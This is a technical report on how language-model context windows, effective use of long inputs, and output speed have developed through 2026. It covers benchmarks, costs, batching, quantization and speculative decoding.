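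Epoch was describing past growth, but anyone who extended the line would have expected enormous windows by now. A leading model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro had a window of a million tokens in June 2025. Over the year and a half to December 2026:

- at 30 times a year, 1 million × 30^1.5 ≈ 164 million tokens
- at 10 times a year, 1 million × 10^1.5 ≈ 32 million tokens

The table compares models released between April and June 2025 with current ones from the same developers. The earlier figures are Epoch's. Anthropic publishes the current figure for Claude. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same window as GPT-6 Astra, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Google listed an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 3 Pro, and the software guide AI Toolbox gives the same number for four Gemini 4 models. The figure for DeepSeek comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*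 (2026). The figures for xAI's Grok and Meta's Muse Spark come from LM Market Cap's model directory, *Large Context Window AI Models*.

| Developer | April to June 2025 | Late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 1 million | Gemini 4 Argon: 1.05 million | almost none |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 1 million | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.05 million | almost none |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 200,000 | Claude Fable 5.2: 1 million | 5 times |
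| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 130,000 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 1 million | 8 times |
| xAI | Grok 3: 130,000 | Grok 4.7: 500,000 | 4 times |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 10 million | Muse Spark 1.3: 1 million | one tenth |

All of these windows are far smaller than even 32 million tokens. Savant's 4 million is an eighth of that and about a fortieth of 164 million.

Developers with short windows caught up instead. In Epoch's data, about a fifth of the models had windows of at least a million tokens, and they came from four developers. LM Market Cap now lists 196 of 428 models with windows that long, from more than 20 developers. This share is approximate because the directory counts some models several times, for example when a provider charges less for delayed processing. The longest window listed is 2 million tokens, for xAI's Grok 4.20.

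Some developers shortened their windows. Google went from 2 million tokens in Gemini 1.5 Pro and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro to 1 million in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI went from 2 million in Grok 4.20 to 500,000 in Grok 4.5 through 4.7. Scout's 10 million was more of a theoretical limit, because Meta had trained the model on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on its position encoding to handle inputs about 40 times longer. LM Market Cap lists Scout's window as 1.3 million tokens.

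Limits on output have continued to rise. Claude Opus 4 could write at most 32,000 tokens in one answer, and Claude Fable 5.2 can write 128,000. Gemini 3 Pro was limited to 65,536. Gemini 4 Argon can in principle write up to 1,048,576, according to the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026) in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, but the input, the model's intermediate steps and the answer all count toward that limit.

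### Claims of 100 million tokens and more

On 3 December 2026, 0G Labs released 0GM-2.0, a model with 35 billion parameters. *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026) compares the model's built-in memory of up to 120 million tokens with the million-token context windows of leading models. The two numbers measure different things, because 0GM-2.0 stores this material and looks up parts when needed instead of taking it all into account at once. The company's previous model, 0GM-1.0, had an ordinary context window of 262,144 tokens that users could extend to 1,010,000 (0G Labs, 2026).

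The distinction is not absolute, since sparse attention also selects a small part of a larger store. The new model builds on Memory Sparse Attention, a method that researchers at EverMind, Shanda Group and Peking University published in March. TechTalks' *How Memory Sparse Attention scales LLM memory to 100 million tokens* (2026) describes it as a way to extend the context window itself to 100 million tokens. Users mainly need the model to find the right passages and connect them.

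0G Labs tested this on ten benchmarks of long-term memory. 0GM-2.0 used its own memory, while its rivals all used the same external search system. 0GM-2.0 beat Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on seven of the ten. On MuSiQue, where each answer requires two to four separate facts, it scored 4.48 out of 5, compared with 2.69 for the original version of the method. But that version had at most 4 billion parameters, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model. The results are good evidence for built-in memory as an alternative to external search. However, 0G Labs did not test the rivals reading the whole input, which they could have done only up to a million tokens.

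Similar announcements have had little result before. In August 2024, Magic said it had trained LTM-2-mini, a model with a window of 100 million tokens, enough for 10 million lines of code. It said the model's attention used about a thousandth as much compute per output token as Llama 3.1 405B's. More than two years later, LM Market Cap's list of models with windows of at least a million tokens does not include LTM-2-mini.

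### Why growth slowed

Early increases in context length required relatively little extra computation per token. By the formulas for Llama 3.1 70B, lengthening an input from 8,000 to 100,000 tokens raises the computation per token by only 80%, because calculations other than attention still make up about half of the total. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raises it ninefold. Sparse and linear attention allow longer inputs before computation rises this steeply, but developers who had reached a million tokens by 2024 had already made most of the easy gains.

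A 164-million-token window would be very expensive to fill. Llama 3.1 70B would need 54 TB of cache for one user, enough to fill the memory of about 670 H100 GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache but would still need more than 140 of them. At Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2, an input that long would cost about $1,300, compared with $8 to fill the model's actual window.

Providers also charge more for long inputs or limit context length by plan. When an input to GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price for the entire request and raises the output price by 50%. An input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.18, and the maximum of 922,000 costs $14.75. According to AI Toolbox, users of the Gemini app without a paid plan get 32,000 tokens, and only the two most expensive plans include the full million.

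Many customers do not use the full context windows available to them. Alex Whedon, Subquadratic's chief executive, told Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*, that the businesses his company works with typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. Whedon sells longer windows and argues that these customers would get better results with more input, so he has no obvious reason to understate their use. Subquadratic had offered a 12-million-token model in May, but Whedon chose 4 million for Savant so that customers could get used to long inputs first.

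There are also cheaper ways to handle large amounts of material. A search system can pick out relevant passages before the model runs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a conversation, and dividing work among several agents, each with its own window. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stayed focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and improved its results by using notes it had written. Gemini 4 Argon helped Google's Chrome team restructure tens of millions of lines of code, 杨 reports. At Epoch's rule of thumb of ten tokens per line, that is hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than the model's window could hold.

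These substitutes lose information, and Zhang considers this the best argument for longer windows. He estimates that a million tokens can hold a four-hour session of an agent's work, while an agent with 128,000 tokens has to condense its history every half hour. It would do so eight times in that session, and each time it may discard something it needs later. At the same rate, 164 million tokens would hold about 27 days of continuous work. Agents that work for days could use much longer windows if the price were low enough.

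Models would also have to use longer windows well. Dotson notes that even the leading models become less accurate as their million-token windows fill up, so their effective context length is shorter than the advertised one. A longer window helps customers little if the model already overlooks things in the current one. This gave developers good reason to improve accuracy within a million tokens first, and probably explains why Google and xAI could shorten their windows without making their models less useful to most customers. A line fitted to past window lengths could not reflect these considerations.

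## How well models use long inputs

Llama 4 Scout can take in 10 million tokens, but Epoch AI estimated that it answered questions with 80% accuracy only for inputs of up to about 460 tokens, less than a page of text. That estimate comes from two fairly demanding tests, and Scout would do better on easier ones. Even when a text fits in a model's context window, the model still has to find the relevant parts and combine them correctly.

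A model's effective context length is the maximum input length at which it performs a given task with a stated accuracy, so it varies with the task and the required accuracy. A model may reliably find a date in a million tokens but make mistakes on a harder task with 8,000 tokens.

Accuracy can fall with input length for two reasons. A longer input has more text that competes with the relevant passage for attention. In many tests, a longer input also makes the task itself bigger. To work out which of 80 leases ends first, a model needs 80 dates, ten times as many as for eight leases.

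### Finding one planted sentence

The simplest test, known as "needle in a haystack", hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. This is like asking when a lease ends if only one sentence gives the date. Leading models now pass this test. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) gave five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, tasks of this kind with 512,000 tokens of input, and the models scored close to the maximum. Strong open models scored above 90% at 128,000 tokens.

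These tests are easy partly because the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how 18 models perform when the wording differs more, using questions such as what the best writing advice from a college classmate was. For each question, Chroma wrote eight possible answers, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it, then hid one of them at 11 positions in texts of eight lengths. The question and answer stayed the same as the text grew, so any decline in performance had to come from the extra text.

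In short texts, the better models found even the loosely worded answers. Accuracy fell as the texts grew, and it fell fastest for these answers. Chroma also added sentences that almost answered the question, such as advice from a professor instead of a classmate. One such sentence lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, especially in long texts. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often confidently gave a wrong one. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference, though it had in early models.

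Chroma works on search tools, an alternative to long inputs, so it stands to benefit from this result. But the study's design isolates the effect of length well, and Chroma published its code. The study tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the size of the decline may be different today.

### Telling similar passages apart

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is a harder test. The model is given a long conversation in which a user makes nearly the same request several times, for example for a poem on a certain topic, and it must reproduce one particular reply, such as the third. In the version with eight "needles", the model must distinguish the correct reply from seven similar ones.

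Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, used the eight-needle version in a comparison of 26 models on eight abilities. For most abilities, they measured scores at 8,000 tokens, 16,000 and so on up to a million, doubling the length each time, and then averaged over the whole range:

average score = Σ (width of interval × mean of the scores at its two ends) ÷ total width

On MRCR, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0% for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but only 49.7% for inputs of up to a million. Lengths beyond 128,000 tokens make up about 88% of the longer range, so its average over those lengths alone works out at about 45%.

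Accuracy fell less on some other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98% on inputs of up to a million tokens when it had to learn a classification from many labelled examples, and many models lost less accuracy on questions about code than on retrieval. Overall scores were on average 24% lower when inputs ranged up to a million tokens instead of 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5% and ranked first over the longer range, while one version of the Chinese model GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%. Some of these losses reflect the size of the models' context windows, because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any input that did not fit.

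Text that nearly matches the answer can make a model fail at a length it otherwise handles well. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random words, or 128,000 tokens, and asked for the only five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 97% of cases. When they scattered eight five-word runs through the list, each with one pair out of order, the success rate fell to 1%. When they put these eight runs close to the correct one, the rate rose to 98%.

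The drop to 1% is hard to interpret. Five words can be arranged in 120 ways, and at least two of these are alphabetical except for one swapped pair in the middle. A random list of this size should already contain more than 400 such runs, so it is unclear why eight more would make so much difference.

The models could also write only up to 16,000 tokens, including their intermediate steps, and most failures came from reaching this limit. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. In word lists from real documents, the scattered runs lowered Opus 4.6's score much less, from 61% to 49%.

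### The 80% accuracy input length

Epoch AI combined results from MRCR and Fiction.liveBench, a test of whether a model has understood a long story, to estimate the input length at which each model's accuracy drops to 80%. It used the easiest version of MRCR, in which only one other passage could be mistaken for the correct one.

For each model and test, Epoch fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and calculated where the line crosses 80%. Suppose a model scores 95% at 8,000 tokens and 85% at 64,000. It has lost 10 points over three doublings, so it should lose another five over one and a half more:

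64,000 × 2^1.5 ≈ 181,000 tokens

Epoch then averaged the lengths from the two tests. If a model had a result for only one test, Epoch estimated the other result from the relationship between the two tests across models. That relationship is loose, since one test's results accounted for only 37% of the variation in the other's.

| Model | Context window, in tokens | 80% accuracy input length, in tokens |
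|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 2 million | 6,855 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 200,000 | 19,614 |
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | 10 million | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 1 million | 2,434 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1 million | 876,930 |

The best result rose 128-fold in less than nine months, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's window was half as long as Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Models got better at using context lengths that were already available. Intermediate reasoning steps probably contributed, since o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, while GPT-4.1 and Scout are not.

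The figure of 876,930 tokens is uncertain. Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, so Epoch extended the line well beyond the data. Because the best models lose accuracy slowly, a small change in a score changes the estimate a lot. In the example above, a score of 86% instead of 85% at 64,000 tokens would raise the result from 181,000 to 256,000. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same date in their names had estimates of 122,505 and 13,643 tokens. The June figure is also more than six times the next highest. Without that model, the increase would have been about 21-fold.

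The choice of test matters even more. On MRCR with eight needles, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Models have clearly improved on this version of the test since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85% on it up to 128,000 tokens in ATLAS, although the two results come from different test set-ups.

Epoch's trend line implies that the 80% accuracy input length grew 3,000-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold. Like Epoch's trend for window size, it automatically includes the first ten models, one of which was Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 76 tokens. Even at the lowest rate in the interval, the best model would have reached about 2.5 billion tokens by December 2026, which was impossible with windows of a million tokens. Epoch warned that the growth rate was hard to estimate precisely.

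### Combining facts from many documents

*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,316 questions that require information from every document in a collection, such as which companies have higher basic than diluted earnings per share. The collections cover finance, education and property. The researchers put the relevant figures from every document into a table and calculated the correct answers with database queries.

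They tested three ways of using Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first, the model received the whole collection at once. In the second, called a "memory agent", it read the collection piece by piece, updated fixed-length notes, and answered from the notes alone. In the third, a search system selected passages that seemed relevant and passed only these to the model. The table gives the share of correct answers for collections of up to the stated number of tokens.

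| Method | 128,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection at once | 80.2% | 50.7% | too long | too long |
| Memory agent | 67.6% | 45.0% | 22.1% | 11.1% |
| Search for passages | 55.9% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Other models lost more accuracy between the first two sizes. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 77.8% to 37.3%, and the open model MiniMax-M1 from 71.0% to 11.6%.

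Much of these declines could come from the larger task, so they do not prove that a model reads each document less reliably in a longer input. The collections in the second group were on average 9.8 times as long as those in the first, which gave proportionally more opportunities for error. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had made mistakes independently and at a constant rate per document, its score would have fallen to 0.802^9.8, or about 12%, but it scored 51%. Its mistakes may have been concentrated in certain difficult questions, which would also make the decline less steep. Even so, a user with a million tokens of reports gets a wrong answer about half the time.

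### Tracking a changing state

Suppose a lease has 40 amendments. Some extend it, some shorten it and some cancel earlier amendments. No sentence gives the current end date, so the model has to work it out from the whole sequence, and one missed amendment can make the answer wrong.

LEAPS, which appeared in October 2026, contains six tasks of this kind. In one, each of 100 tables has three balls hidden under five cups. The input lists thousands of swaps, and the model has to state where the balls on one particular table end up. Other tasks involve piles of coins, buy and sell orders in a market, and code that goes through a series of edits.

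Leading models do not pass these tests. At 512,000 tokens, the five commercial models often did no better than simple guesses on the cups, coins and market orders. For the coins, the guess was the number in each pile at the start. When Yen and colleagues tested open models at several lengths, some scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while scores for finding planted facts changed much less.

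Six more tasks require a model to learn a pattern, for example to predict a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games. Most models could not benefit from extra examples, even though these should make the pattern easier to learn. Scores sometimes rose at first but fell again as the input grew longer.

Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code. A short program could follow the cups without error, so these results do not measure what an agent with programming tools could do. The researchers set this rule because many real tasks are less orderly. Lease amendments, for example, rarely come in a form that a simple program can process.

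The token limit on intermediate steps also affected the results. One Qwen model wrote out the swaps one at a time and ran out of tokens after the 817th, although only about one swap in a hundred concerned the table in the question. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens improved results little further. Several open reasoning models did worse than the base models they came from, partly because they ran out of tokens before answering. But in ATLAS, reasoning models generally lost less accuracy than other models as inputs got longer, so reasoning seems to help with long inputs only when the model has enough tokens to finish.

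The commercial models in LEAPS were recent, but Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after the study, and may do better.

### Working with short contexts

Avoiding long inputs may be better if models use them poorly. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to do this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The first was frequent compaction, for tasks that take an agent many steps. When the conversation reaches a set length, the model writes a handover note with the goal, established facts, changes made so far, failed attempts and next steps. The software then deletes the conversation and starts a new one with the original task and the note. Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries worked less well because they covered everything that had happened instead of focusing on what the model would need next.

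The table compares accuracy with the full history and with limits of 48,000 and 16,000 tokens. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real software bugs, Terminal-Bench 2.1 on command-line tasks, and FRAMES on questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Limit of 48,000 | Limit of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 73.6% | 68.8% |
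| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 88.8% | 84.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 50.6% | 48.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 88.8% | 85.4% |
| FRAMES, Opus 4.5 | 81.0% | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| FRAMES, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.2% | 88.7% | 87.1% |

Across six benchmarks and all the limits tested, the change in score ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 5.6. When Belcak and colleagues had the models start afresh after every action, Opus 4.5 still scored 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4%. However, half of the tasks never needed more than about 8,000 tokens at once.

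However, most of these tasks were not very long. On SWE-bench Verified, the median full history was 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the 48,000-token limit, at least half of the tasks involved no compaction. With the 16,000-token limit, the median was one compaction for Opus 4.5 and two for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study therefore provides good evidence that a strong model can handle a few compactions, but much less evidence about work that lasts for days and would require hundreds.

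Weaker models also coped less well. At the 16,000-token limit, Gemma 4 31B fell from 65.2% to 58.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mainly because it wrote so much that it made little progress between compactions. Belcak and colleagues suggest training models specifically to pass a written state from one step to the next, which might reduce such losses.

The second method, selective reading, was for tasks with long documents. The researchers stored the documents as files, and the model searched them for keywords and read short excerpts. On AA-LCR, which has 100 questions about document sets of around 100,000 tokens, Opus 4.5's score rose from 65% to 84% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 82% to 83%. On LongBench v2, another long-document test, Opus 4.5's score fell by 0.4 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by 1.8.

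Shorter contexts may not be the main reason for the gain on AA-LCR. In the study, the models wrote fewer than 500 tokens per question when they received all the documents at once, but about 3,000 when they read selectively. This extra work alone could have improved the answers.

The largest gains came from tests with planted facts, but the comparison on these tests seems to have been unfair. On BABILong, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 70.7% to 94.0%. The test has 550 questions at five text lengths from 64,000 to a million tokens, so the average text would have been nearly 400,000 tokens long if the questions were spread evenly across those lengths. But GPT-5.6 Sol used only 69.4 million input tokens in the full-text condition, or about 126,000 per question. The model apparently received shortened texts, some of which may have lacked the facts it needed. Opus 4.5 could not have read the longest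 texts in full, because its context window holds only 200,000 tokens.

Belcak and colleagues illustrate what compaction can lose with the example of an agent that observes a long series of coin tosses and later has to report one of them. A short note cannot hold every result. Their solution is to save the full history outside the context window, in a file that the agent can search.

CorpusQA appears to contradict their conclusion, since both the memory agent and the search system did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the whole collection. But the memory agent could read everything only once, and the search system could not collect a figure from every document. An agent that can search repeatedly, save figures and run calculations has neither limitation. Lu and colleagues produced part of their answer key in much this way. For two of the four document sets, language models extracted figures from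 one document at a time, and a program combined them. When people checked 1,000 extractions from each set, they agreed with 94% and 99%, and a second review found that the models had been right in every disputed case. This method worked because the researchers had decided in advance which figures to extract. A long window is more useful when nobody knows beforehand which details will matter.

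## How models came to write faster

A model that searches documents instead of reading them all at once has to write more. Belcak and colleagues' experiment used 3,000 tokens per question, which take a minute to write at 50 tokens per second. A few years ago, a model was considered fast enough if it wrote as quickly as a person could read. Epoch AI considers that standard obsolete because agents now work through long chains of steps that nobody reads as they appear.

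### Waiting, writing and total output

Time to first token depends mainly on how long the arithmetic takes. By the formulas for Llama 3.1 70B, prefilling the 16,000-token lease takes about 2.6 quadrillion operations. An H100 chip can sustain around 700 trillion per second in practice, so one chip needs 3.7 seconds and eight need about half a second. The user also waits for the request to travel and for a machine to become free. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) that in February 2026 it halved the time to first token in its coding tool Codex by keeping a connection open and rewriting parts of its software.

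Output speed for one user depends mainly on how fast the chips can read their memory. Throughput is the total number of tokens a machine produces per second for all its users. A machine that serves 100 people at 50 tokens per second each has a throughput of 5,000 tokens per second.

Throughput can rise without users noticing any change in speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure measures how much work all the chips can do, not how fast one agent writes.

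### The memory bandwidth limit

During decode, the chip needs all the parameters that the model uses for a token, and it needs them again for the next token. They do not fit in the fast memory next to its arithmetic circuits, which on an H100 holds about 50 MB. The chip therefore has to read them from its main memory each time. This sets an upper limit for ordinary decoding:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

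An H100 GPU can read at most 3.35 TB per second from its memory. Generating each token requires reading all of the model's parameters, which takes 21 milliseconds if there are 70 billion of them at one byte each. This limits the speed to about 48 tokens per second. In practice, chips reach perhaps three quarters of their rated bandwidth, which lowers the limit to 36. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle 99% of the time.

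Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. The Llama models use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, between rounds of attention, and a small network selects a few of them for each token. Model names often give both the total and active parameter counts. K2 Horizon 375B A23B, for example, has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token.

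At the same bandwidth, a model with 32 billion active parameters of one byte each can write at most about 105 tokens per second. The experts that a token does not use still take up memory, because the next token may use them. A large mixture-of-experts model therefore needs several chips, even though it reads only a small part of its parameters for each token.

### Why providers serve many users at once

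Once the chip has read a parameter, it can apply it to many users' tokens before it reads the next one. Providers therefore process requests in batches. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for Epoch AI, calculates the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters:

batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

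For an H100, this is about 300 requests, so up to about 300 people could share a chip without slowing each other down if parameters were the only thing it had to read.

But each user also has a separate key-value cache, which the chip must read for every new token. For the lease, Llama 3.1 70B's cache is 5.2 GB. The table shows what happens when eight H100s serve several users who have each pasted in a lease of the same length. The figures are based on one-byte parameters, full bandwidth and a rent of $2 per chip per hour, and leave out delays between the chips.

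| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 356 | $12.48 |
| 8 | 239 | 1,915 | $2.32 |
| 32 | 113 | 3,607 | $1.23 |
| 64 | 66 | 4,230 | $1.05 |

Serving 32 users at once instead of one cuts the cost by 90%, and each user still receives 113 tokens per second. Doubling the number to 64 saves only another 18 cents, because the chips then spend most of their time reading caches. A provider can therefore offer the same model on the same chips at very different speeds. Alderson, a software developer, found that in mid-2026 different companies served the open model GLM-5.2 at speeds from under 30 to 129 tokens per second.

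Long inputs make batching less effective. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, with an input of 100,000 tokens. Each user's cache is 36 GB, so with more than about seven users the chips read more cache data than parameter data. Reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, however many users share the machine. Besides making long contexts possible, the smaller caches described earlier therefore make them faster and cheaper.

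Batching also reduces the advantage of mixture-of-experts models, because different users' tokens need different experts. If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token and the choices are random, the share of experts that the chips must read for a batch of b tokens is:

share read = 1 − (31/32)^b

The chips read 3% of the experts for one user, 64% for 32 users and 96% for 100. The limit of 105 tokens per second therefore applies when the chips serve a single user. With a full batch, they read nearly the whole model but still do far less arithmetic per token than they would for a model without experts.

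### Delays between chips

Eight H100s can read eight times as much per second as one, which would raise the limit for the 70-billion-parameter model from 48 to 383 tokens per second. But each chip then holds only part of every layer, and the chips must combine their partial results before they can continue. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer, or 320 per token for a model with 80 layers. In the simplest version of the model:

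time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√chips − 1) + bytes of parameters ÷ (chips × bandwidth)

As the number of chips increases, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, using two bytes per parameter and Erdil's figure of 3.3 TB per second.

| H100 chips | Exchanging results | Reading parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
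| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

Speed peaks at 26 chips, and adding more slows the language model down, however much is spent. A fuller version of the calculation adds a fixed delay of about 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange between chips. Each token requires 320 exchanges, which adds 2.2 milliseconds, so even chips with infinite bandwidth could not exceed about 460 tokens per second.

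Larger models are slower because they have more parameters to read and usually more layers, which require more exchanges. Erdil finds that the achievable speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Google's measurements of its PaLM models on its own chips fit this well. The shortest times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest model was 68 times the size of the smallest and took eight times as long, close to the square root of 68, which is 8.2.

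The same analysis implies that speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth would make a model about 26% faster. Alderson, however, expects the new memory in the chips that NVIDIA and AMD are about to deploy to at least double output speed by itself. A gain that large is plausible for long inputs and large batches, where chips spend most of their time reading caches, but not for a short request that a provider already serves as fast as it can.

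Erdil assumed chips in groups of eight, with slower links between groups. NVIDIA has since built racks in which 72 chips share fast links. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a June 2026 talk by Artificial Analysis, lists such racks among the reasons that queries have become cheaper. The table's numbers are therefore probably too low for current machines, but the trade-off remains because the chips still have to exchange results in every layer.

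### Fewer bits per parameter

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 or 4 bits halves or quarters the amount of data the chips must read. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so small groups of parameters usually share a scaling factor that adjusts those values to the group's range.

Erdil's model gives the following results for Llama 3 70B, assuming that the provider balances speed against cost:

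- 16 bits: 83 tokens per second at $0.70 per million tokens, on 13 chips
- 8 bits: 99 tokens per second at $0.37, on 7 chips
- 4 bits: 122 tokens per second at $0.23, on 4 chips

Speed rises by less than half, because rounding doesn't reduce the delays between chips. The cost falls by two thirds. Gains can be larger if rounding makes the model small enough to fit on a single machine. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits, so only the 4-bit version fits on a machine with eight H100s, which have 640 GB in total.

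Rounding can also make a model less accurate. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, found that reducing its whole MiMo-V2.5-Pro model to 4 bits impaired its reasoning and programming. The company therefore rounded only the experts, which contain most of the parameters, and trained the model to work with the rounded values. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports that overall ability stayed about the same. Customers may not know how far a provider has rounded a model, and Artificial Analysis now tests whether different providers' versions of the same open model are equally accurate.

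### Speculative decoding

Decode leaves so much arithmetic capacity idle that a model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to produce one. In speculative decoding, a much smaller model drafts the next few tokens one by one, and the main model then processes the whole draft at once, as in prefill. This gives the main model's probabilities at every position of the draft.

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) showed how to do this without changing what the main model writes. Suppose the small model gives "June" an 80% probability as the next word in an answer about the lease, and the main model gives it 60%. If the small model drafts "June", the software accepts it with a probability of 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. The word then appears in 80% × 75% = 60% of answers, as often as it would with the main model alone. The software always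 accepts a drafted token if the main model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model does.

After a rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model had rated too low. If it accepts the whole draft, the main model's calculation supplies one further token. Each step therefore produces at least one token. With a draft of γ tokens and a constant acceptance rate α, the average is:

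tokens per step = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

With four drafted tokens and 80% acceptance, each step of the main model produces an average of (1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ 0.2, or about 3.4, tokens. If drafting each token takes 5% as long as a step of the main model, drafting four adds 20% to the time per step, so the overall speed-up is 2.8 times. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model.

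The 2024 survey *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* ran several such methods on the same model and found a wider range of speedups. On Vicuna-33B, the best method, EAGLE, was 2.1 to 2.8 times as fast as ordinary decoding in most tests, while the original approach was 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Another method, which looks for matching text in the input instead of using a second model, barely helped in some tests but nearly doubled the speed in one.

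The gain depends on how predictable the text is. A model quoting a lease back to the user will have more drafts accepted than one writing a poem. Output speed therefore now depends partly on the task, which is why Artificial Analysis varies its test prompts.

The benefit of speculative decoding also depends on how busy the machine is. In the example, the main model processes five positions to obtain 3.4 tokens, so it does about 49% more arithmetic per token. This adds almost no time if the arithmetic circuits would otherwise be idle, but a large batch already keeps them busy. In Erdil's calculations, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a 12% higher cost, and the best batch size falls from 80 requests to 26.

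### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model fills in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. It starts with a row of blank positions, and in each round it predicts all the blanks at once and keeps some of the predictions for the next round. If it fills a tenth of the positions in each round, it finishes a 1,000-token passage in ten rounds, while ordinary decoding needs 1,000 steps. Each round takes more arithmetic than an ordinary step because the model processes the whole passage, but it still reads the parameters only once. More rounds generally improve the text but slow generation.

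The start-up Inception released Mercury, the first commercial model of this kind that Willison knew of, in February 2025. Its successor, Mercury 2, is the fastest model in the July 2026 comparison. Google showed Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, and Willison recorded it at 857 tokens per second. Google promised only that it would match Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, at five times the speed.

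Google then said nothing more about diffusion until June 2026, when it released DiffusionGemma as an open model. Willison received 2,409 tokens from it in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 per second including the initial wait. Diffusion may not account for all of that speed, because only 4 billion of the model's 26 billion parameters are active. At one byte per parameter, an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters could in theory reach about 840 tokens per second on one H100.

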